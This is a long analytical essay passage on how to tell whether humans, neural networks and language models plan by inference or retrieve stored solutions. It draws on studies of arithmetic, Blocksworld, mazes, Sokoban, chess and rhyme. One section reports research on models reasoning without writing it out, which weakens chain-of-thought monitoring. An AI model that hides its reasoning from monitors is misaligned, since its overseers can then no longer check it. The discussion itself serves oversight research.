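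Thevenot and colleagues then trained 19 people for 25 sessions. Without the 5s, the slope fell from 536 to 217 milliseconds per letter, which is still plenty of time to count. Six people were never faster on the 5s than on the 4s, and at the end each extra letter still took them 265 milliseconds. Six others became faster on the 5s at some point and stayed that way, and the other seven showed no consistent pattern. When a second experiment added the number 6, the 6s became unusually fast instead, which suggests that people memorize the problems that would take the most counting.

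Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice speeds up counting instead of replacing it. Their conclusion is convincing for the six people who never sped up on the 5s. It might also explain why Logan and Klapp's participants did so badly on new letters, since going from A to O thousands of times gives no practice with the letters from P to Y.

A stricter test would leave a few problems from the practiced half of the alphabet out of training. Someone who has practiced C + 5 many times has gone through every letter needed for C + 4. C + 4 should therefore be quick the first time it appears if they have only become faster at counting, and slow if they have stored answers.

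In 1997, Rickard reported clear evidence that people can stop calculating and start remembering. In two experiments with other kinds of invented arithmetic, people relied entirely on memory by about their sixtieth encounter with a problem, and what they had learned was highly specific to the problems they had practiced. But the power law held only within each strategy, not across all the data together, and Rickard rejected Logan's theory in favor of one in which people do not run the two strategies at the same time.

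### What an average slope can hide

There is a similar dispute about whether adults count or remember when they add small numbers. Six-year-olds take about 400 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, because they count up from the larger one. Adults take only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit. Groen and Parkman suggested in 1972 that adults remember the answer 95 percent of the time and count on the other 5 percent, which would give an average of 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the alternative that adults solve small sums by counting very quickly and automatically.

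The individual times are more useful than the average for choosing between these explanations, because the average is 20 milliseconds under both. Occasional counting would make a few answers much slower and not affect the rest, whereas fast counting would make every answer slightly slower as the numbers grew.

Researchers also don't agree on a slope below which counting must have stopped. *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly counted patterns of dots. The slope leveled off at around 100 milliseconds per dot, and the researchers treated anything at or below that as a sign that people were responding automatically. Thevenot and colleagues treat nearly the same slope, measured per letter, as compatible with counting.

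### Reusing a route

When people go through the alphabet, each letter brings up the next and they have nothing to choose between, so this is not means-end inference. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) studied people who did have to choose. Participants moved among six places, winning or losing points with every move. Most amounts were small, but three moves lost 70 points and one, from place 1 to place 2, won 140. On each trial, a participant started at a random place and tried to find the best sequence of three to five moves. Each place had two ways out, so five moves allowed 2⁵ = 32 routes.

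Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, explain how people reduced this work. People tended to stop considering a route once it involved a large loss. They also broke the problem into shorter stretches, most of which ended with the 140-point move, and reused stretches they had already worked out.

These shortcuts lowered scores only slightly. From place 5, the best five-move route is 5-1-2-5-1-2, which earns 140 twice and loses 70 three times, for a total of 70 points. It begins with one of the big losses, so a person who stops at those would rarely reach the gains. Participants most often chose the second-best route, worth 60 points.

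Different people came to favor different stretches, depending on what they had done early in the experiment. This is evidence of reuse because everyone had the same map and rewards, so that history should not have influenced someone who worked out each route afresh. People also combined the two processes within a single trial. Their choices and response times suggested that when they had no useful stretch from where they were, they moved one place on and tried to plan from there.

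*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* suggests a way to model this, in which a planner saves its solution to a recurring problem, such as getting from the bed to the bedroom door, and inserts it into longer plans. STRIPS reused its saved solutions in much the same way. An inserted solution should add little to the pause before the first move, however many steps it contains, so the pause will grow with the number of new steps instead of the length of the whole plan.

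A person can also work out the beginning of a plan and leave the rest to habit. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, found that people plan a certain number of steps ahead and then rely on cached values for what lies beyond, and that they plan fewer steps when they have less time. Someone who looks two steps ahead would judge a route by

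reward of step 1 + reward of step 2 + cached value of the place reached.

This person would take longer on a two-step problem than on a one-step problem, but no longer on a ten-step problem than on a two-step one. An experimenter who compared only problems of two or more steps would find no difference in time and might wrongly conclude that the person wasn't looking ahead at all.

### Practice that makes people look further ahead

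In alphabet arithmetic, practice lets people skip steps because the same 80 problems keep coming back. In a board game, most positions after the first few moves are new to the player, so remembered answers help less. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied practice in such a game, a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board.

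The researchers used a computer model to estimate how far ahead a player was looking, since nobody can see this directly. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches ahead through the moves that look most promising. They adjusted the model until its choices resembled a particular player's, then used its search depth as an estimate of how far ahead that player looked. To check the model, they used it to predict how long people would take and where they would look. They found that better players planned further ahead.

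The estimate depends on the model being roughly right, because a player who had learned to recognize strong positions could make good moves with a shallower search. The response times and eye movements help because they are evidence about the search that doesn't depend on the quality of the moves. The experts also reconstructed positions from memory more accurately than novices. Practice had evidently improved both their planning and their memory, so we can't tell from a player's skill which of the two they are relying on.

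### Combining the two measures

Retrieval alone can produce a rising slope in response time. Logan describes experiments in which people memorize a short list and then say whether a given item was on it. Early in practice, they take longer when the list is longer. A robot that retrieves plans might likewise take longer to search as its store of plans grows, or to read out a longer plan before it starts. An experimenter should therefore vary the number of steps while keeping the size of the store the same.

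A flat slope can come from inference if the system can do several things at once. A robot with enough processors could consider ten routes in the time it takes to consider one. It would have more trouble speeding up its reasoning about the drawer and the cupboard, because it cannot know that it needs the cupboard's contents until it has worked out that the drawer is locked. Adding steps that depend on each other is therefore a better test than adding alternatives.

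Suppose a system's response time rises steeply with the number of steps on new problems but stays flat on practiced problems made from the same parts. Neither account can easily explain this pattern alone. If the system only retrieved, it would have no stored answers to the new problems, and it is hard to see why each additional step should take about the same amount of time. If it only inferred, practice should have made it faster at everything built from those parts, not just the problems it had seen. The obvious explanation is that it works out an answer the first few times and remembers it afterward.

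An experimenter could look for this pattern in the robot by letting it practice on some chains of drawers and cupboards, then rearranging the same keys and locks into chains it had never practiced. She would also need to know everything it had practiced before the experiment. Logan points out that this is often hard to establish even for people.

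## Reasoning length in language models

A language model's response time depends heavily on its hardware, so researchers usually count its reasoning tokens instead. These are the words and parts of words the model writes before its answer. If this count worked like response time in people, it would grow with the number of steps the model had to work out and stay low when the model could recall a plan.

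### Tokens and seconds

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT made the most direct comparison in 2025. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how they gave people and reasoning models the same problems, drawn from seven types, then timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' tokens. The longer a problem took people, the more tokens the models wrote. This pattern also held across problem types. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles, the colored grids that came before ARC-AGI-3, took the most of both.

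Some of this match could come from the length of the problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.669 between an item's length and the time people took on it, so length could account for about 45 percent of the variation in their times (0.669² ≈ 0.45). After a correction for length, token counts still rose with human time, for example in GPT-OSS-120B (p < 0.001). However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match over 50 items, although one model, o4-mini, wrote more on the items that took people longer.

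A model may also have learned how much text usually goes with each kind of problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing a model's reasoning budget did not change how closely its token counts matched the time people took. The paper suggests that the match comes from training rather than from what the model does as it solves each problem.

Even a perfect match between token counts and human response times would not show whether a model infers plans or retrieves them, because human times reflect a mixture of calculation and retrieval. In Logan's account, people speed up with practice because remembering an answer becomes faster than counting. Arithmetic problems and ARC puzzles also require an answer rather than a series of actions, so to study means-end inference we need token counts from planning problems.

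### About 47 tokens a step

Bernd Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected such counts in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which target blocks were buried in towers. The model had to dig them out and, when there were several, stack them in a given order. The prompt listed in scrambled order which block was on which, so the model first had to work out how the towers were arranged.

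When the targets lie in different towers, the shortest plan has

C = Σ 2·d(b) + 2(k − 1)

actions, where d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the sum runs over all the targets, and k is the number of targets. Each block in the way costs two actions, one to lift it off and one to put it on the table. The bottom target stays where it is, and each of the others costs two more actions to pick up and stack. In one problem with fifty blocks, the goal is to have b3 on b16. Seven blocks lie on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan has 2·7 + 2·3 + 2·(2 − 1) = 22 actions.

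When its plan worked, the model wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whichever way the problems grew. At that rate, the 22-step problem takes about 1,000 tokens, and a 422-step problem that the model also solved takes about 20,000.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as puzzles about a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The table becomes a root, the hand becomes a "transfer node" that can hold one thing, and an arrow from one block's point to another's means the second block sits on the first. Four operations for detaching and attaching points replace the four Blocksworld actions, so the shortest plans stay the same length.

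| How the problems grow | Valid plans with blocks (shortest possible) | Valid plans with graphs (shortest possible) |
|---|---|---|
| One target, higher and higher towers | 13 of 48 (13) | 14 of 48 (14) |
| More towers, one target in each | 14 of 43 (9) | 13 of 43 (5) |
| More towers, two targets in each | 18 of 50 (5) | – |
| Height, towers and targets all increase | 16 of 33 (16) | 14 of 33 (14) |

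The many failures were partly due to the size of the problems. In the last series, LAMA, the classical planner used as a baseline in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, solved only 7 of the 33 problems, though it had just a minute for each. Gemini solved a graph problem that needed 1,284 steps, more than twice as many as the longest blocks problem it solved in that series, but it failed the graph version of the 22-step problem.

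So the model did not need words about blocks and tables. As with Mystery Blocksworld, though, it could have recognized the structure and used the usual method.

The third series is more revealing because its targets interfere with each other. The new tower takes blocks from the old towers in turn, so the model can't deal with each old tower separately. The shortest plan also puts some targets straight onto the new tower instead of setting them down on the table first. If d(i) is the depth of the deeper target in tower i and there are N towers, the shortest plan has

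C = Σ 2·d(i) + 2N

actions. Gemini found valid plans about as often as in the second series, but most were 20 to 35 percent too long. With twelve towers, for instance, it took 182 steps where 152 would have done. (The main text puts the success rate in both series at about 58 percent, but the counts in the appendix give 36 and 33 percent.)

Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the best method for separate towers and falls back on a less efficient one when the towers interact. That sounds like retrieving a method, but the long plans are weak evidence for it, because LAMA, which certainly searches, needed 260 steps for the same twelve-tower problem.

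### What a steady rate could mean

Bohnet and colleagues consider two hypotheses about how Gemini did this. It may simulate the problem step by step in its reasoning text, keeping track of which blocks have become free. Or the network may represent connected blocks close together, as on a map, and find the right tower without tracing the chain of blocks. They think the evidence strongly supports simulation. Looking up a place on a map should not take more text when the tower is higher, and in a published summary of its reasoning the model traces the blocks above b3 and lists all seven in order. The map may also help, but finding out would require access to the network's internal activity.

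Simulation in this sense may not be means-end inference. Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model repeatedly applied a pattern, such as "take off the top block and put it down." The steady rate suggests that the model did little searching. If two actions looked promising at every step and it had to try every combination, a 20-step plan would mean more than a million sequences, and each further step would double the number. We would expect a constant amount of reasoning per step if the model already had a method. It could have derived that method from the rules or retained it from the many descriptions of Blocksworld in its training text, and the rate could be the same in both cases.

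The simplest explanation for longer reasoning on longer plans is that a longer plan takes more tokens to write. If an action such as "unstack b37 from b14" takes 12 tokens, a model that drafts the plan in its reasoning and then writes it out three more times to check it will use 48 tokens per step, even if it retrieved the whole plan from memory. The published summary contains both a draft of the actions and a check of them. People don't normally write out the answer during the pause before their first move, so reasoning tokens are a worse measure than response time in this respect.

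Long reasoning can also consist of many small retrievals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied OLMo 2, a model whose training text is searchable. In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list of fruits, and it wrote "appearing 5 times" when the right number was six. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text, and the model's ranking of possible next tokens closely matched how common each resulting phrase was. Across tasks, Li and colleagues traced up to 67 percent of wrong tokens mainly to frequent continuations of the words just before them.

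### Long searches on empty grids

A maze can have a short way out that is hard to find, so plan length is not always a good measure of difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, measured difficulty by the work a search program has to do. They used A*, a standard algorithm that always explores next the place with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the number still to go. On a grid, h can be the distance across plus the distance up or down, ignoring walls. The program can record each cell when it first comes up for consideration and again when the program explores it, so a longer search leaves a longer record.

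Palod and colleagues generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and ran A* on each. They then trained a network with about 380 million parameters, small by current standards, from random starting values to write A*'s search record and then the route. It solved 80 percent of 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, and on these the length of its search record visibly followed that of A*'s.

Next they gave it 100 grids with no walls. These are very easy for A*, because the estimate h is exactly right and the program never explores a cell off a shortest route. The model produced a valid route on only 5 of the 100. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. On another kind of maze, unlike those it was trained on, the length of its record had no visible relation to the difficulty. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how close a problem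 is to the training data, and that the apparent match on familiar mazes comes from approximate recall.

The empty grids, though perhaps easy for A*, were unlike the model's training mazes, where exactly one route joined any two cells. On an empty grid, a goal ten cells across and ten cells down can be reached by 184,756 equally short routes, and the model had never had to choose among equally short routes. Its failure shows that its skill was narrow, but a model with broader training might not have the same trouble.

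This result and the steady 47 tokens can therefore both be right. Gemini 3 Pro is a very large model with general training, whereas the maze network had learned only to copy searches of one kind of maze. Blocksworld is also one of the most familiar planning problems, and even the maze network's reasoning length tracked difficulty on familiar problems. The rate of 47 tokens comes only from plans that worked, while Palod and colleagues included failures that continued until they reached the limit. Gemini's success on the graph puzzle is harder to attribute to familiarity, since few texts present Blocksworld that way, but the underlying problem is the same.

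The two studies also measured different things. In these Blocksworld problems, a longer plan means both more blocks to trace and more actions to write, so an experiment would have to separate the two to show which one the tokens reflect.

### Equal plans and unequal searches

Suppose the number of reasoning tokens is

T = a + bL + cS,

where L is the number of steps in the plan, S is the number of situations a search has to examine, and a is a fixed cost. Then b is the cost of writing out a step, and c is the cost of examining a situation. If S is always twice L, a rate of 47 tokens a step means only that b + 2c = 47. The model could be spending everything on writing (b = 47, c = 0) or most of it on search (b = 7, c = 20).

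An experimenter can tell these apart by keeping the plan length fixed and varying the search. She could make pairs of mazes in which the only way out always takes 20 moves. In the easy maze, a wall closes each side passage right at the junction. In the hard one, the side passages are open and run on for some distance before they end. If a search has to examine 40 cells in the first maze and 200 in the second, the predictions, leaving out the fixed cost, are far apart:

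| What the tokens pay for | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Only writing (b = 47, c = 0) | 940 | 940 |
| Mostly search (b = 7, c = 20) | 940 | 4,140 |

The easy and hard mazes have to look much alike. If the hard ones took more text to describe, or looked more complicated, a model could write more about them out of habit. Leaving the sealed passages in place prevents this because the two mazes then differ by only a few walls. Both kinds should also be equally similar to the mazes in the model's training data, or the experimenter may repeat the problem with the empty grids. She should also choose hard mazes that are hard from both ends, because the model might work backward from the exit.

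If the model wrote much more for the hard mazes, that would be good evidence that it was searching, even if it had learned to search by copying A*. There is no obvious reason why longer dead ends would make a model write more if it were retrieving the route.

Chess offers a similar control for people, since the answer is always a single move. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12 million online games. Players spent more time on positions where further thought would help more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. An experimenter could likewise ask a language model for only the first move out of the maze. But the model might still write the whole route in its reasoning, so she should also keep the routes equally long.

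### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

Reasoning sometimes gets shorter as a puzzle gets harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time, with 25 attempts at each size. The models at first wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which a model stopped solving anything, it began to write less, usually while well below its length limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

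Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason. Critics objected to two of the puzzles. The first was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least

2ⁿ − 1

moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, the answer for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000 that applied to Claude and DeepSeek-R1. A model could know exactly what to do and still fail.

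In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that the models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, well within the token limit, and that with 8 disks the first wrong move came at around move 40. That reply is convincing for the smaller puzzles but less so for 12 disks, because the prompt told the models to list every move whenever they explored a solution and again in the final answer. Two lists of 4,095 moves, at ten tokens per move, would alone take about 82,000 tokens.

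The second dispute was over a river-crossing puzzle. Several actors, each with an agent, must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues had included problems with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. A model that soon gave up on one would have been right, but would have been counted as failing and reasoning too little. The revised version omits these problems and cites an earlier collapse at three pairs, a problem that takes only 11 crossings. Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but made a mistake after only about four moves of the three-pair crossing.

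Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained few larger river-crossing problems. This retrieval explanation is plausible because a well-known procedure produces every move in the Tower of Hanoi. But a model also has more conditions to check at each crossing, which would make the task harder even for a system that inferred its plan.

Another finding weakens the collapse as evidence against inference. When the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so the difficulty was probably carrying out a long series of moves without a mistake. The models are also nearly two years old, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

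Models can also write more when they are about to fail. Gemini's failed Blocksworld plans tended to come with more reasoning than its successful ones. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that models write more on a problem when they get it wrong, whereas people who get it wrong spend less time on it. Experimenters who use token counts to measure planning should therefore stick to problems that the model usually solves.

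### Reasoning that is not written out

A token count also misses any work that a model does without writing, and models can now do much more of that. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, gives figures for mathematics problems that models solved without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

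OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability to how well a model predicts text after pretraining and to some changes in network design, such as looping. A looped model runs its text through the same layers several times before it writes each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that the same models wrote about as much on most tasks whether they looped four times or eight. A thousand tokens would take 4,000 passes through the layers with four loops and 8,000 with eight. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model. That would fit its high score on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none."

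Silent reasoning mainly weakens the evidence against search when a model does not write more for the hard mazes. Suppose a model that searches used to write more for them nine times in ten, and a model that retrieves does so two times in ten. If a model did not write more, the likelihood ratio was 0.1/0.8, which cut the odds of inference to an eighth of what they were. If a model that searches now does half of its searches silently and writes more only five times in ten, the ratio is 0.5/0.8, and the odds fall by only three-eighths. Writing more is also weaker evidence of search than before, but it still raises the odds by a factor of 2.5, down from 4.5.

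An experimenter can partly correct for search that a model does without writing by first making it answer immediately and measuring how large a search it can manage. She can then compare easy and hard mazes that all require much larger searches. A network can do only a limited number of sequential operations per token, so if each step of the search depends on the one before, the model will have to write during a long enough search or fail. She would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

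## Checking behavior against the inside: Sokoban, chess and rhyme

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, but they can't do the equivalent with a crow's brain. In a few cases, one group has argued from a network's behavior that it plans, and other groups have then looked inside the network to check.

### A network that learned Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and one careless push early on can make the level unsolvable.

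Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes. It learned from reward alone, without a model of what pushing does or a procedure for searching through moves. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its internal activity over to the next move.

Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues asked how such a definition should apply to a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly, and chose to judge their own network by its behavior instead. They proposed three signs of planning. A planner should cope with new situations, since it can work out answers it hasn't stored. It should learn from little data, since the rules of a game are easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better when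 it has more time to compute.

| Mark | Test | Main network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | New levels with four boxes | 99% solved | 96% for a large network without recurrence |
| New situations | Seven boxes instead of four | 3.5% loss | 18.5% loss for a smaller version |
| Little data | Gap between training levels and new ones, after training on 10,000 levels | 6.5 points | 33.5 points for the smaller version |
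| Thinking time | Up to ten idle steps before the first move, on harder levels | About 5% improvement | No such improvement for a simpler recurrent network |

Most of this is weak evidence against a learned policy. The new levels changed the layout but not the rules, and a policy trained on 900,000 levels might handle that. The network's ability to learn from little data may come from how it is built. It applies the same connections at every square, so what it learns about a wall in one corner also holds in the others, whether it is learning a policy or learning to plan.

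The gain from thinking time is more informative. The robot with the six-line policy would gain nothing from waiting in the hall, because its first action depends only on what it sees. But a system that needs time to look through a large store would also gain from waiting.

### Reading the plan

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) and Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained networks of the same design and looked for plans inside them. Both groups used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predicted pushes usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network,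 the probe predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also changed the activity to see whether the moves changed. Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. When they altered its last layer to represent the long route instead, the player walked the long way in 98.8 percent of levels. In another set of levels, it pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random alterations of similar size produced these results in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of levels, respectively.

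So the network has a plan before it acts, and the plan guides its moves. That isn't enough for means-end inference, because the same is true of the robot with the fixed list. An experimenter could read all five actions from the list and change what the robot does by editing it. To rule out retrieval, she would need to know how the network got its plan.

### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start of each level, which gave the network fifteen extra passes through its layers. Over these passes, the plan they read from the network came to match the player's later moves more closely. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

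Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps helped the network most in levels with long solutions. In levels that the network solved only with these extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

The network also gained time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to idle for six steps eliminated about three-quarters of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network usually went on to make the same moves as before.

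Like the language models that went in loops on the 8-puzzle, the Sokoban player returns to where it was, but its plan improves faster while it circles than at other times. A loop therefore counts against means-end inference only if the system is no closer to a solution when the loop ends.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plan:

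1. Parts of the network act as maps of the grid, with separate maps for each direction. High activity on a square in a "right" map means that a box on that square will go right.
2. The network first marks a few squares around the boxes and targets.
3. Its connections extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A mark in a "right" map spreads to the next square on the right, which is where a push would take the box.
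4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a route that runs into them and erases it, so that another route can take over.
5. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the maps had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the rest of the network's stored activity lowered it by 10.5 percent.

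I would call this means-end inference because the targets supply the goal, the connections contain information about what a push does and where it is impossible, and the network combines the two afresh in each level. It doesn't seem to calculate which route is shortest, and favors short routes only because their two ends meet sooner. But means-end inference requires only a plan that works, not the best one.

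Guez and colleagues' marks thus gave the right answer for this network, although one of them, learning from little data, is doubtful. The smaller version did badly with little data, yet Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that the paper's main findings also hold for a network of that size. This mark may reflect how easily a network learns to plan more than whether it ends up planning.

Failures can mislead too. The 2024 network, adapted for larger grids, could not solve simple zigzag corridors on grids of 16 by 16 or more, however much thinking time it had. In 2025 the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a level of 40 by 40. It already had a method that worked on large grids, and had looked limited to familiar sizes only because its longer routes were too unstable.

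### Chess without a search program

Chess programs normally search many continuations before they move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had a strong engine, Stockfish 16, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. To play, the network predicts a value for every legal move and picks the move with the highest.

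The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, in which it had to find every move of the solution. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so a lookup table of exact positions can't explain this score.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But a network can learn to predict the results of a search without searching. Cached values that carry over to similar positions would also explain its strength, so we can't tell from its record of wins whether it searches.

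The network's most obvious weakness doesn't settle whether it looked ahead either, though it seems to suggest that it didn't. In completely winning positions, it sometimes switched between winning plans and occasionally failed to win. But the training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100 percent, whether it took three moves or five. Even a network that found both checkmates would have had no reason to choose the faster one, and it had no memory of which plan it had started.

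Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a different network, which suggests moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero, and ran it without the engine's search program. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its choice should depend on what it represents about h4.

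To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the activity for the square of the player's second move sharply lowered the odds of the right first move, on average by enough to take a move from a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect. A probe also identified the player's second move in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

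These were puzzles that the network had solved and a weaker version had not, so the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of moves in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that Leela's network reasons about tactics in parallel.

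A network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network ranked highest at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked highest at some layer, but the network ended up playing another. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found when it was given these puzzles.

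Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network's later layers favored safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Some of these were checkmates in two, and an observer who saw the network miss them would conclude that it had not looked ahead. A failure can rule out inference only if the system acts on what it infers, and this network often did not act on what it had inferred.

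### Rabbits and habits

The evidence for planning in language models comes largely from poems. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features (patterns of activity that researchers can link to a word or idea) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit," so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

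Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this into a test with two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** a feature that is active early promotes a word that the model writes later.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing that feature changes the next word and at least one word in between, and the later word no longer appears.

If a feature meets both criteria, Nainani and colleagues say the model is planning. If a feature promotes the later word but matters only immediately before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

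They gave nearly the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues about sound and about compulsion (from "had to grab") seem to have combined to produce the word. Both models found a valid rhyme, so scoring only the rhymes would not have distinguished them.

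The same small model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is item 1 in the code. A feature for the "1" was active well before the model wrote it. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the instruction to use the second item. Nainani and colleagues leave some cases undecided. When the later word already appears in the prompt, for example, the feature may reflect the prompt rather than a plan.

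### Disagreement in 2026

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, conclude instead that even models with a billion parameters plan their rhymes. They tested 23 models, including members of the Gemma 2 family, by changing the internal activity at the end of a poem's first line to resemble that of lines with another rhyme. After one first line, Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing." With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light."

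Part of the disagreement may come from what each group changed. Nainani and colleagues suppressed a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme sound. Changing the model's activity at the end of the first line may alter which sound it has to match, without affecting any word it has chosen.

*Where's the Plan?* gives some support to this doubt. In the larger models it tested, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But when the researchers replaced that activity to change the rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched often, in up to 63 percent of attempts. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second.

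Maar and colleagues also used a test that needs no access to the network's internals. They removed the first line of a poem and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line again. If the model had chosen its words to lead up to the rhyme, it should often return to the same rhyme even when nothing in the prompt calls for one. Every model did so more often than chance. This is a better behavioral criterion than whether the poem rhymes, because it measures how well the rest of the line prepares for its ending. In "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," for example, the earlier words hardly prepare for "habit."

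### A word chosen in advance

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why reading a future word from a model's activity does not show that the model planned it. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict the later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. They therefore count a case as planning only if the representation of the later word causes the model to write both that word and earlier words that fit it.

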